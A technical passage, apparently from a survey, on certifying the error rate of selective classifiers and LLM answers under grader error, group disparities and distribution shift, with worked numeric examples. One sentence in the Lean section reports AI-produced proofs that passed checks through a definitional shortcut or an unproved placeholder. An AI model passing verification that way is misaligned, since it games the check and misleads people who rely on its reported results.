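The certificate limits the share of accepted answers that the grader would mark wrong. Suppose that share is 5%. If the grader also passes some wrong answers, the true selective risk is higher. How much higher depends on what the grader's error rate is a percentage of:

| The grader wrongly passes | True selective risk |
|---|---|
| 2% of the wrong answers | 5.1% |
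| Wrong answers that make up 2% of accepted answers | 7% |
| Wrong answers that make up 2% of all answers, at 40% coverage | up to 10% |

The first figure is 5%/0.98 and the second is 5% + 2%. In the third row, all the missed errors could be among the accepted 40%, and they would then make up 5% of those answers. This worst case is plausible because a fluent wrong answer can get both a high confidence score and a passing grade.

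The opposite mistake only reduces coverage. If the grader marks every wrong answer as wrong but also marks 3% of the right ones as wrong, a graded risk of 5% corresponds to a true risk of 2.1%, so the classifier declines more often than it needs to.

A user can account for errors the grader misses by having a person check answers it passed. Suppose the threshold keeps the graded risk at or below 5%, except with probability 2.5%. The person then checks 300 new answers that the classifier accepted and the grader passed, and finds no errors. At most 1.22% of such answers are wrong, again except with probability 2.5%. The true selective risk is therefore at most 5% + 95% × 1.22% = 6.2%, with 95% confidence.

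Model graders can be inconsistent. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) studies how well models translate mathematical statements into Lean, with GPT-5.2 as one of the graders. In each of ten pairs of translations, GPT-5.2 accepted one and rejected the other, yet Lean proved that the two translations were logically equivalent in nine of the pairs. In one pair, the translations were identical but received grades of 10 and 2. These are the pairs on which the grades differed, so they don't show how often GPT-5.2 makes mistakes.

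### Scores for generated text

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability. The simplest confidence scores use these probabilities. Others are based on comparing several answers to the same question.

| Score | κ(x) | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | average log-probability of the answer's tokens | none |
| Minimum token probability | probability of the least likely token | none |
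| Self-consistency | share of sampled answers that agree with the most common one | several answers per question |
| Semantic entropy | minus the entropy of the sampled answers, grouped by meaning | several answers, and comparing them |
| Stated confidence | the number the model gives when asked how sure it is | a few tokens |

In its simplest form, semantic entropy gives κ(x) = Σ p_c ln p_c, where p_c is the share of sampled answers with meaning c. If eight of ten answers mean one thing and two mean another, κ is −0.50. If all ten agree in meaning, κ is 0, even if their wording differs. Many questions may tie for this top score, and if their error rate is above r*, even the strictest threshold fails to meet the target.

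Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, compared confidence scores for model judges, which read two answers to a question and pick the better one. They measured the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct judgement above a randomly chosen incorrect one. On one benchmark, GPT-4's AUC was 0.64 with the model's own probability and 0.55 with its stated confidence. The much smaller Mistral-7B scored 0.46 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Semantic entropy raised its AUC only to 0.57.

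Sampling several answers doesn't always improve predictions enough to justify the extra computation. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) tested how well several signals predict whether Qwen3-4B can solve a maths problem. The minimum token probability of a single answer had a macro F1 score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect. With five answers per problem, self-consistency scored 0.78 and semantic entropy 0.75.

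### The certificate covers a whole pipeline

For a language model, f and κ include everything that affects the answer or its score: the prompt, the model version, the sampling settings, the number of samples and any documents the system looks up. Bourigault and colleagues therefore state their guarantee for the complete frozen pipeline, from generating candidate answers to selecting one. The grader must also stay the same across the calibration set, because it defines what counts as an error.

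Random sampling does not invalidate the guarantee if the system samples the same way during calibration and deployment. But retrying a declined question changes the pipeline. If a borderline question has a 30% chance of acceptance on each attempt, three attempts raise that to 66%. Borderline questions then make up a larger share of the accepted answers than they did in calibration.

### Judges that pass on hard comparisons

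Jung and colleagues wanted model judges that agree with people at a guaranteed rate. They count a judgement as an error if it differs from the human majority, or from the single human label in data sets with only one per comparison. To compute their score, Simulated Annotators, they prompt the judge five times, each time with a different set of example judgements, and average the probabilities. This score raised the AUC to 0.72 for GPT-4 and 0.63 for Mistral-7B in the comparison above. The prompt examples must come from outside the calibration set because they are part of κ.

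Each comparison goes first to Mistral-7B, then to GPT-3.5, then to GPT-4, stopping at the first judge whose confidence reaches its threshold. If none does, the system declines to answer. Fixed-sequence testing at level δ/3 sets each judge's threshold, using the calibration examples that the earlier judges declined. The selective risk of the whole system is a weighted average of the three judges' risks, so it is at most r* if each judge's risk is at most r*.

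The proof treats the examples left for the second judge as a fresh sample. This is nearly right, because the first judge's scan stops before it reaches most of them. But the scan has already used the labels of the few examples between its last passing threshold and its first failing one. Calibrating each judge on separate data would fix this.

With δ = 10% and 1,000 random splits of each data set, Jung and colleagues report:

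| Data | r* | Calibration examples | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 10% | 500 | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| ChatArena (chatbot answers) | 15% | 500 | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J (chatbot answers, ties allowed) | 20% | 392 | 42.6% | 90.2% |

On ChatArena, GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the judgements that the system released. GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it was the only judge and declined no comparisons. When it used the plain rule to decline comparisons, it met the 15% target in only 54% of splits.

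The average error on ChatArena was 14.2%, surprisingly close to the target for a calibration set of 500 examples. At 63.2% coverage, about 316 of those examples are accepted. Even a single test at the full δ of 10% would allow at most 38 errors among them, or 12%, and testing three judges at δ/3 each is stricter still. Averaging 14.2% error while keeping 91% of splits on target would normally require about ten times as many accepted examples. The calibration set may have been larger than the paper states, or the bound may have been looser. Either way, a user with 500 labels would probably get lower coverage than the paper reports.

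### Question answering

In *COIN*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) apply Clopper–Pearson and Hoeffding bounds to a single generated answer per question. For free-form answers, κ is based on semantic entropy, and an answer counts as an error if its semantic similarity to the reference answer is 0.7 or less. They use half of each data set for calibration, set δ to 5% and average over 100 random splits. COIN's guarantee is a high-probability one, unlike the pooled guarantee that the counterexample above refuted in LEC, a later work by the same first author.

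On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, COIN with Qwen2.5-14B kept 85% of the right answers at a target error rate (r*) of 15%, compared with 49% for a method based on conformal selection. The average test error stayed below the target.

For some models, COIN appears to do better with Hoeffding's bound than with Clopper–Pearson. With Vicuna-13B and r* = 25%, it kept 92% of the right answers with Hoeffding and 79% with Clopper–Pearson. But Hoeffding's bound is never the tighter of the two, so it can't certify a lower threshold on the same data. Its apparent advantage comes from the scoring, which gives a split zero whenever its test error exceeds r*. Clopper–Pearson allows an error rate closer to r*, so sampling noise in the test set pushes it over more often.

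Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, use almost the same method, with semantic entropy from ten samples and a similarity cut-off of 0.6. This lower cut-off is more lenient, so the two papers' error rates are not directly comparable. The table gives their results with Clopper–Pearson at r* = 5%, using half the data for calibration and 100 splits. They don't state their δ.

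| Data | Model | Error if it answers everything | Coverage | Test error | Splits with no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (free-form) | Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62.1% | 4.0% | 0 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 23.8% | 3.8% | 34 |
| TriviaQA | Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 29.9% | 5.7% | 99 |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 66.1% | 4.4% | 0 |
| CommonsenseQA | Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 4.1% | 5.5% | 86 |

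Coverage and test error are averages over only the splits that certified a threshold. For the two Vicuna models, few splits did, and the average test error of their thresholds was above the target. The guarantee allows this because it limits how often a calibration set produces a false certificate, not what share of the certificates are false. If 90 of 100 calibration sets certify nothing and five of the other ten certify a threshold that is too risky, the failure rate is 5%, but half of the certificates are false. A user who can barely certify a target therefore has reason to be suspicious of the certificate or to require a smaller δ.

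Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee for a fixed grid of K thresholds, each tested at δ/K. The proof does not cover their printed algorithm, which tests every calibration score at the full δ and continues after failures. They justify the full δ by fixed-sequence testing, but that requires stopping at the first failure. COIN's rule is too strict. It requires every stricter threshold to pass, including one that accepts a single answer, where the upper limit on the error rate is at least 95%. Taken literally, the rule would certify nothing unless many answers tied for the best score. Starting the sequence at a less strict threshold, as described earlier, fixes both rules.

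Whether the method works depends mainly on the model. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, data set, score and target, with target error rates up to 20% and δ = 10%. The tasks ranged from question answering to extracting names and filling in data fields. Hoeffding's bound certified 51 combinations, empirical Bernstein 72 and betting 80, or 11%. The six models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, and for most tasks their overall error rates were far above the targets. Their average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% on data fields to 80% on one set of factual questions. The bounds should certify more combinations for stronger models with lower error rates.

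### Mathematical answers checked with Lean

In Bourigault and colleagues' system, Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes 32 solutions to each problem, and the system groups those with the same final answer. A second model, the translator, turns each of the four most common answers into statements in Lean, and an automatic search tries to prove them. The system then selects the most common of the answers that have a proof. The selected answer counts as an error if it differs from the reference answer.

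The selection rule combines three scores: the share of solutions whose answer was turned into a well-formed Lean statement, the share whose answer has a proof, and the margin, which is the share that gave the selected answer minus the share that gave the most common other answer without a proof. The margin contributed the most. The selected answer was right 98% of the time when the margin was at least 0.5, and 10% of the time when it was negative.

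The full results of the comparison described earlier (r* = 15%, δ = 5%, 151 calibration problems) show how much depends on the translator:

| Translator | Problems with a proof | Certified with Bonferroni | Certified with a single test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28% | 0 of 20 partitions | 12 of 20 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 79% | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 64% | 13 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

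With the 8B translator, the certified rules accepted about 48% of test problems and got 2% of them wrong. The 32B translator certified less often. It produced well-formed statements about as often, but the fixed set of proof tactics could prove fewer of them. Harder problems also yielded fewer proofs. With Qwen2.5-Coder, the average share of solutions with a proved answer fell from 44% at the easiest of five difficulty levels to 16% at the hardest. Neither method certified a 10% target on the two hardest levels or on a separate set of competition problems.

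The 15% target was too easy to show any benefit from Lean. Taking the most common of the 32 answers was right 91% of the time. At that accuracy, 151 calibration problems contain about 14 errors, which gives a Clopper–Pearson upper limit of 14.1% at δ = 5%. With a typical calibration set, this simpler system would therefore have been certified at 100% coverage.

Lean guarantees that a proof is correct, but not that the proved statement matches the original problem. Bourigault and colleagues checked a sample by hand and estimated that only about 43% of the proved statements matched. For a problem about a triangle inscribed in a parabola, the right answer was 16√3, but the only proved answer was 16, and its proof showed that 16 = 16. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports similar failures. In one project, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition. In another,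 an audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs because they used a placeholder that makes Lean accept the result without proof.

Such proofs don't invalidate Bourigault and colleagues' certificate. The system uses Lean to select an answer and set its confidence, but the calibration uses reference answers to identify errors. If a misleading proof leads the system to accept a wrong answer, the calibration counts it as an error, which lowers coverage. If every answer proved in Lean had been counted as correct, the certificate would not have accounted for these errors.

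### Automatic labels and mass spectra

*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* presents Conformal Labeling, a method for deciding which machine-made labels to keep and which to send to people. An error is a wrong label, and for images κ is the largest softmax score. The method gives the batch guarantee, so it has no δ. It computes each p-value from only the mislabeled calibration examples, then makes the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure less strict according to the model's estimated error rate. Apart from a random term that makes the p-values slightly smaller, these two changes cancel, leaving the same rule as conformal selection in the previous section.

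Without the adjustment, p-values computed from errors alone leave most of the permitted risk unused. If 10% of all labels are wrong, an unadjusted 5% target would hold the expected share of wrong labels to 0.5%. With the adjustment, the method had an error rate of 4.72% on hard maths problems at a 5% target, while a rival method reached 11.32%. On an easier set, it kept 95% of the right labels, compared with 43% for the best alternative. SGR, one of the paper's baselines, aims for the high-probability guarantee, which requires a wider margin, so lower coverage doesn't make it a worse method.

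Jürgens and colleagues apply SGR itself to identifying molecules. A mass spectrometer breaks a molecule into fragments and records their masses as a spectrum. A model uses the spectrum to predict which of 4,096 structural features the molecule has, then ranks the candidates in a database by how well they match the predicted features. A prediction counts as an error if the true molecule is not among the top K candidates, for K = 1, 5 or 20. The data are the 231,104 labelled spectra of the MassSpecGym benchmark.

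The best scores measured uncertainty about the ranking of the candidates. Uncertainty about the structural features was a poor predictor of whether the ranking would succeed, but it worked best when the goal was to predict the features accurately. The probability of the top candidate also worked well, and it requires only one run of the model.

In the benchmark, the true molecule is always among the candidates, so SGR's certificate does not cover a laboratory sample whose molecule is missing from the database. The certificate also requires independent calibration spectra. If 1,000 error-free spectra came from 125 compounds, with eight spectra per compound that were always identified correctly or incorrectly together, they would count as only 125 examples. The upper limit on the error rate at δ = 5% would then be 2.4% instead of 0.3%.

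### When the model is updated

A certificate is no longer valid once any part of the pipeline changes. Yang and colleagues trained models to judge in advance whether they could solve a problem, and the training sometimes changed what they could solve. After one form of fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B kept only 13% of its original maths performance. Labels showing which problems a model could solve before training were then inaccurate, so Yang and colleagues retested each trained model before evaluating its judgements.

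Updating a model can break the guarantee even if the update makes the model more accurate. Suppose a model gets 20% of questions wrong, and its threshold accepts 60% of questions with a selective risk of 4%. An update halves the overall error rate to 10% but also raises the model's confidence, so the same threshold now accepts 95% of questions. If the accepted questions that the model gets wrong make up 8% of all questions, the selective risk is 8/95, or about 8.4%, roughly twice what it was before.

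After an update, the user can keep the calibration questions and reference answers but must generate new answers, grade them and choose the threshold again. Human preferences between two fixed texts also remain valid when only the judge changes. If the developers used the calibration results to improve the new version, the data are no longer held out.

A single test of the old threshold on a new model needs fresh examples. The user chose that threshold partly because the old model happened to do well on the old questions, and the new model will probably do well on many of the same ones. Anyone using a model through a provider should also request a fixed version, since the provider may otherwise replace the model without changing its name.

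### One certified answer or a set of candidates?

Conformal prediction instead guarantees that a set of candidate answers contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%, averaged over questions and calibration sets. For a multiple-choice test with 999 calibration questions, the user records one minus the model's probability for the right option on each question, sorts these values and takes the 950th smallest as a threshold. For a new question, the set includes every option for which one minus the model's probability is at or below the threshold. The set may contain one option for an easy question and all of them for a hard one.

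Wang and colleagues object that such sets often contain wrong candidates, so the user has to choose among the candidates. Dong and Shinnou add that many systems have to return one answer or none. For free text, a set built from sampled answers also can't contain the right answer if the model never produces it.

If a system releases an answer whenever the set has only one member, more than 5% of the released answers can be wrong, because the 95% guarantee applies to all questions together. Suppose 600 of 1,000 questions get a single-member set and 50 of the 1,000 sets omit the right answer. If all 50 are among the 600, the error rate of the released answers is 8.3%. Controlling that rate requires a bound on selective risk, and controlling it for each type of question may require separate thresholds.

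The mass-spectra study combines the two approaches. For K = 20, each accepted spectrum comes with a list of 20 candidate molecules, and SGR bounds how often the true molecule is missing from these lists. A chemist can then test 20 candidates instead of searching the whole database.

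## Does the guarantee hold for each group, and when the data change?

The guarantee limits the average error rate on the examples the classifier accepts, when they come from the same population as the calibration examples. One group within that population can have a much higher error rate than the average, and the average can change in a different population.

### A 5% average that hides 20%

Suppose a classifier serves a majority and a minority, and its threshold has a true selective risk of exactly 5%:

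| Group | Accepted answers | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 30 | 3.3% |
| Minority | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

A certificate for r* = 5% is correct here, although one in five answers for the minority is wrong.

Now let the minority grow from 10% to 30% of inputs, while the classifier still accepts the same share of inputs in both groups. The selective risk becomes 70% × 3.3% + 30% × 20% = 8.3%. The classifier, the threshold and the error rate within each group are the same as before, but the certificate is now false. In general, if group i makes up a share sᵢ of inputs and has coverage cᵢ and selective risk Rᵢ,

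R(θ) = Σ sᵢ cᵢ Rᵢ / Σ sᵢ cᵢ.

Declining more inputs doesn't always help the group with the higher error rate. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Erik Jones and colleagues reported that abstention can widen the gaps between groups. Invented numbers show how:

| Group | Errors if it answers everything | Errors among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 90 of 900 (10%) | 12 of 600 (2%) |
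| Minority | 25 of 100 (25%) | 14 of 50 (28%) |
| All | 115 of 1,000 (11.5%) | 26 of 650 (4%) |

This can happen if the classifier relies on a cue that is usually right for the majority but misleading for part of the minority. Its mistakes on the minority then have high confidence, so raising the threshold mostly removes correct answers with low confidence.

### Why there is no useful guarantee for each input

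A user might want a stronger guarantee, that every accepted input has an error probability of at most r*. Without assumptions about the distribution, a procedure can meet that guarantee only by declining nearly every input.

This follows from comparing two populations that differ only in a small patch of similar inputs around an input x. The patch makes up one millionth of each population, so a calibration set of 1,000 examples misses it at least 99.9% of the time. In the second population, f is always wrong in the patch, so with δ = 5%, a valid procedure must decline x in at least 95% of calibration sets. Calibration sets that miss the patch look the same in both populations. The procedure must therefore also decline x in at least 94.9% of sets from the first population, even if f is always right in the patch. The same argument applies to every input that has such a patch around it.

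The argument fails for inputs that recur often, such as forms with only a few possible entries, because the calibration set then contains many copies of each. It also fails if we assume that similar inputs have similar error probabilities, but then the guarantee depends on that assumption. A guarantee for each group is a compromise that doesn't need this assumption, provided each group is large enough to test.

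### What separate thresholds cost

To guarantee r* in every group, the user can treat each group as its own population and divide δ among the groups. At r* = δ = 5%, a single population needs 59 accepted examples without an error. Two groups need 72 each, and ten groups need 104 each, or 1,040 in total. If a group makes up 2% of inputs and has 50% coverage, a random calibration set needs about 10,400 labelled examples to include 104 accepted ones from that group. Sampling each group separately avoids most of this labelling, because a group's test requires only random draws from within the group.

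Group certificates also keep the overall selective risk at or below r* when the groups' shares change, because that risk is a weighted average of the group risks. This holds as long as the inputs within each group don't change.

Using a different threshold for each group requires knowing which group an input belongs to. If the group is unknown, a single threshold must pass the test in every group. Taking the strictest of the separately certified thresholds doesn't guarantee the error rate in every group, because a group's selective risk can rise when its threshold rises.

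In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) arrange the groups in a tree, with all inputs at the root and narrower groups below. The system first compares an input's confidence with the threshold of the narrowest group containing that input. If the confidence is too low, or the group has no certified threshold, the system tries the next larger group. It calibrates each larger group's threshold only on the examples that the narrower groups left unanswered, and divides δ equally among all groups.

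The test used ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions, randomly split in half 500 times, with r* = 10% and δ = 5%. The questions were grouped as easy, medium or hard by the model's confidence.

| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, tree | Splits over target, one threshold | Splits over target, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 11% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 9% | 0% |
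| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 9% | 3% |

For Qwen3-4B, dividing δ among the groups accounts for about 11 of the 37 points of lost coverage. Most of the rest comes from calibrating the larger groups on leftover questions, which tend to be harder.

In another test, Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then raised the share of hard ones from a third to half. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the target in 47% of splits for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B. With a separate threshold for each group, and without the tree, it never exceeded the target. They had defined the groups by the same confidence score that they thresholded, so raising the share of hard questions also raised the share of low-confidence ones. When they defined the groups by a different model's confidence, the error rate still exceeded the target in 31% to 39% of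 splits for the three models with a single threshold, and in 2% to 7% with separate thresholds.

These figures overstate the effect of the shift, because the error rate with a single threshold exceeded the target in 9% to 11% of splits even without the shift. Small calibration sets, the paper's explanation, should not cause this, because a Clopper–Pearson limit is valid at any sample size. Noise in the test halves probably contributed, as did picking the lowest passing threshold from a list of 100 without correcting for multiple testing. The tree method picks thresholds the same way within each group, so its proof has a gap, which fixed-sequence testing would close.

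The tree's guarantee also applies to the answers given at each level, not to all the answers in a group. Suppose the hard group's own threshold releases 100 answers, 8 of them wrong. The root threshold then releases 50 more hard answers, 13 of them wrong, and 100 easy ones, all correct. Both thresholds meet the 10% target, with error rates of 8% and 8.7%, but 21 of the 150 hard answers are wrong (14%). A strict guarantee for each group requires dropping the fallback, which lowers coverage.

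### Groups that were missing from calibration

Group thresholds can't cover a group that nobody knew about. Zhou and Wang tested this case by splitting the same simulated data in two ways. The data contained six groups that differed in how many answers were wrong, how well the scores separated right from wrong answers, and how high the scores were overall. The random split put all six groups in both the calibration and test data. The grouped split used three groups for calibration and the other three for testing.

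The table shows how often the Clopper–Pearson rule's test error rate exceeded the target in 100 trials. With δ = 10%, exceeding it in up to 10% of trials is acceptable.

| r* | Random split | Unseen groups | Unseen groups, after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |

Rules certified with Clopper–Pearson or betting exceeded the target on unseen groups in 9% to 30% of trials. The lowest of these rates are compatible with the permitted 10%, but the Clopper–Pearson rates at the two higher targets are not, with 95% intervals of 19% to 37% and 21% to 40%. At the 10% target, coverage (the share of inputs answered) was 64% in the random split and 62% on unseen groups, so someone monitoring only coverage would not have noticed a problem.

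The repair computes a threshold for each calibration group and applies the strictest, which comes from the hardest group, to all of them. This cut average coverage from 62% to 2% at the 10% target, and from 90% to 28% at the 20% target. Each group had only 200 calibration examples, and after correcting for three groups and 200 candidate thresholds, a 10% target requires every group to have 83 accepted examples with no errors. The repair also guarantees nothing for a new group, which may be harder than any calibration group.

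On image data, the certified rules stayed within the permitted failure rate on average. Zhou and Wang calibrated the detector of AI-generated images on real photographs and fakes from four image generators, then tested it on fakes from three others. Clopper–Pearson exceeded the target in 2% of trials at r* = 10% and 6% at r* = 20%. But the failures depended almost entirely on which generators were missing from calibration, and the three hardest were VQDM, ADM and Stable Diffusion 1.5. In another 100 trials at the 20% target, Clopper–Pearson never failed when calibration lacked at most one of these three. It failed in 21% of trials when two were missing and in every trial when all three were.

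There are 35 ways to choose three unseen generators from seven. If all 35 are equally likely, these rates average about 10%, which happens to equal δ. But that average doesn't apply to a user whose new images come from the three hardest generators.

The machine-sound detectors showed the same pattern. At a 40% target, testing on unseen machine types raised Clopper–Pearson's failure rate from at most 2% to between 18% and 26% for three of the four scores. Valves caused nearly all the failures. For one score, the rule failed in 63% of the trials that had valves among the unseen machines and in none of the others.

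### Reweighting the calibration examples

Under covariate shift, some inputs become more common and others rarer, but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. If the user knows how the inputs have changed, they can still use the old labelled examples by correcting for the change in proportions.

Write p_old(x) and p_new(x) for how common input x is before and after the shift, and define its weight as

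w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x).

Let A(x) be 1 if the classifier accepts x and 0 if it declines, and let e(x) be the probability that f is wrong on x. The new coverage is

Σ p_new(x) · A(x) = Σ p_old(x) · w(x) · A(x) = E_old[w · A].

The new joint probability of accepting an input and getting it wrong is

Σ p_new(x) · A(x) · e(x) = Σ p_old(x) · w(x) · A(x) · e(x) = E_old[w · A · error].

This equation needs covariate shift, because it uses the same e(x) before and after. Dividing it by the new coverage gives the weighted selective risk:

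R_new(θ) = E_old[w · A · error] / E_old[w · A].

In the two-group example, the minority's share rises from 10% to 30%, so its weight is 3, and the majority's falls from 90% to 70%, so its weight is 0.78. The 30 majority errors and 20 minority errors become 30 × 0.78 + 20 × 3 = 83 weighted errors. The accepted answers still have a total weight of 1,000, so the risk is 8.3%, as before.

Clopper–Pearson doesn't apply directly to a weighted sum, because the terms are no longer all 0 or 1. The user can rewrite the risk limit as E_old[w · A · (error − r*)] ≤ 0 and apply a betting or empirical Bernstein bound. Alternatively, the user can keep each calibration example with probability w(x)/B, where B is the largest weight. The kept examples are then random draws from the new population, so Clopper–Pearson applies to them, but only about one in B examples remains, or about 333 of 1,000 in the two-group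 example.

Weighting can't help with kinds of input that were absent from the old data. It also requires the right weights. The user can sometimes calculate these from known group shares, but usually has to estimate them by comparing unlabelled inputs from the old and new populations. Errors in the estimates can invalidate the guarantee.

### Allowing for the worst case

If the weights are unknown but the user can limit them, a stricter target can absorb the shift. Suppose no accepted input becomes more than b times as common or less than a times as common. In the worst case, every error becomes b times as common and every right answer a times as common, so

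R_new ≤ b · R / ( b · R + a · (1 − R) ).

This multiplies the odds of an error by at most b/a. If inputs can become anywhere from half to twice as common, b/a is 4, and a risk of 5% could rise to 17.4%. To keep the new risk at or below 5%, the user must certify a risk of at most 1.3% on the old data. At δ = 5%, that takes 230 accepted examples without an error, instead of the 59 needed to certify 5%.

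The weights need a lower limit because, without one, right answers could disappear from the accepted inputs altogether and the risk could reach 100%. The limits are assumptions about future data, and the calibration set can't confirm them.

### Labels for the risk, unlabelled inputs for the coverage

In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study the case where a user has m labelled examples from the old population and u unlabelled inputs from the new one. The user wants selective risk of at most r* and coverage of at least c_min, both in the new population. Their procedure either refuses or returns a threshold that meets both targets, except with probability δ.

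The unlabelled new inputs are enough to test the coverage. Testing the risk requires labels, which exist only for the old population, so the labelled examples must be weighted. The amount of data needed depends on how close c_min is to the greatest coverage any rule could achieve at risk r*.

In the earlier three-group population, where the hardest inputs have a 30% chance of error, the greatest coverage at a 5% risk is 86.8%. If the user asks for 80%, the slack s is 6.8 percentage points. At 80% coverage, the classifier gets 2.3% of all inputs wrong, while the limit is 5% × 80% = 4%. The difference of 1.7% equals s × γ, where γ is the error probability of the last inputs added minus r*, here 30% − 5% = 25%.

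The labelled data must be able to detect a difference of size γ · s, and the unlabelled data one of size s. Up to constants and logarithms, Liu and colleagues find that the user needs

m ≈ c_min / (γ · s)² and u ≈ c_min / s².

Halving the slack quadruples both numbers. In the example, γ = 25%, so the labelled requirement is 16 times the unlabelled one, ignoring constant factors. A procedure that knows the weights can succeed with about this much data. The proof that less data isn't enough covers target risks from 20% to 90% and coverage floors up to 60%, so it doesn't apply to a typical target risk of 5%.

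### When the weights are unknown

Liu and colleagues prove that if we know only that the weights have an upper limit, and r* and c_min are both 50%, no valid procedure can reliably certify every case that comfortably meets the targets, however much data it has.

Their proof divides much of the input space into tiny cells and groups the cells in pairs. In each pair, f is wrong 75% of the time in one cell and 25% of the time in the other, but nobody knows which is which. The two cells are equally common in the old population, but in the new population one is three times as common as the other. The error rate over the pairs is 62.5% if the more common cells are the hard ones and 37.5% if they are the easy ones.

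Labelled old examples show which cells are hard and unlabelled new inputs show which are common, so a procedure needs both kinds of data from the same pair to connect the two facts. With 1,000 labelled examples, 10,000 unlabelled inputs and a billion equally common pairs, the expected number of pairs with both is only 0.01. The procedure can't distinguish the safe case from the unsafe one, so it must usually refuse in both. The argument holds for any amount of data, because there is always a harder population with even smaller cells.

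A valid procedure therefore needs some limit on how finely the weights can vary. Liu and colleagues divide the inputs into a fixed number of cells beforehand and assume that the weight is constant within each. The procedure then works as follows:

1. Split the labelled old examples into two parts, and do the same with the unlabelled new inputs.
2. Use one part of each to estimate every cell's weight as its new share divided by its old share, up to a maximum of B.
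3. For each threshold on a fixed list, use the remaining labelled examples to compute an upper limit on the average of w · A · (error − r*). The threshold passes if this limit is below zero by at least an allowance for errors in the weights.
4. Use the remaining unlabelled inputs to compute a lower limit on coverage, which must be at least c_min.
5. Among the thresholds that pass both tests, return the one with the highest lower limit on coverage. If none passes, refuse.

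In simulations with 1,024 settings, a version that knew the true weights certified a threshold in 583, and the version with estimated weights did so in only 8. Neither returned a false certificate. A worst-case method certified nothing. A method that used estimated weights with no allowance for error certified a threshold in every setting, but in 662 of them it failed significantly more often than permitted. When Liu and colleagues violated the assumption about cells by making the weights vary with the error probability inside them, the procedure issued false certificates and gave no indication that anything was wrong.

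They then tried the procedure on question answering, with labelled questions about Wikipedia articles (SQuAD) and new questions about news stories (NewsQA). The targets were an error rate of at most 10% and coverage of at least 60%, with δ = 5%. They tested Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the procedure refused in all 1,000 resamplings of the data for each model.

Refusals from such a cautious method are weak evidence that the targets were out of reach. The labels for the news questions, which the procedure had not used, are better evidence. Based on these labels, Llama could answer about 5% of the questions at a 10% error rate, and DeepSeek about 21%. Even at a 20% error rate, DeepSeek could answer only 52.5%. More calibration data would therefore not have helped. The method with no allowance for error certified Llama in 99.9% of the resamplings, with an actual error rate of 28%.

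### Fresh labels from the new population

Labelling a random sample of the new inputs makes weights unnecessary, because the calibration set then comes from the population on which the classifier is used. All the earlier methods then apply without assumptions about the shift.

Salem and colleagues measured how many labels this takes. They moved Llama-3.1-8B from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, to ARC Challenge, with r* = 10%. The threshold from the old test gave 29% coverage, and estimated weights raised that to 38%. The table shows the coverage from new labels alone:

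| New labelled questions | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0% |
| 50 | 28% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 250 | 68% |
| 500 | 70% |

No threshold could pass with 25 labels, because this target requires at least 29 accepted answers even when all of them are correct. Pooling 500 new labels with the old ones gave only 42% coverage, so including the old data made the result worse.

Changing the prompt can also require new labels. When Qwen3-4B was prompted to reason step by step, its old threshold gave an error rate of 20%, against a target of 10%. Recalibration lowered the error rate to 7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%.

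*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) describes a system built around fresh labels. Operators of a power grid must check whether the loss of any single line would overload another. A full calculation for every possible outage takes too long, so the system uses a fast approximation to give each outage a danger score and skips the full calculation for outages that look safe. In selective classification terms, f's answer is always "safe", a low danger score means high confidence, and an error is a skipped outage that would cause an overload.

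At each operating point, the system draws a random sample of outages, runs the full calculation on them and uses the results to choose a threshold by fixed-sequence testing with Clopper–Pearson bounds. It then runs the full calculation on every outage whose estimated danger is above the threshold.

The proof treats the list of outages as fixed and only the sample as random. Sampling without replacement from a finite list makes the error count no more variable than a binomial count, so the Clopper–Pearson limit remains valid. The order of the thresholds depends only on the danger scores, so the labels can't influence it. The guarantee therefore holds however the grid has changed since the last check. But the rule as printed starts with the strictest threshold, so it needs the less strict starting point described earlier.

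The certified rate covers all outages below the danger threshold, including those in the sample. If a share q of these outages is in the sample, the error rate among the unchecked ones is at most r*/(1 − q). With r* = 15% and q = 20%, this bound is 18.75%.

On a model of a large European grid, a new control policy changed the operating conditions. Of the outages that a threshold calibrated on old data let through, 67.1% would have caused an overload, against a target of 15%. The audited system reduced this to 1.1% while running 47% of the full calculations. Reweighting by danger score would not have fixed the old threshold, because under stress many dangerous outages received scores that had previously indicated safety. The probability of an error at a given score had therefore changed, which violates the covariate shift assumption.

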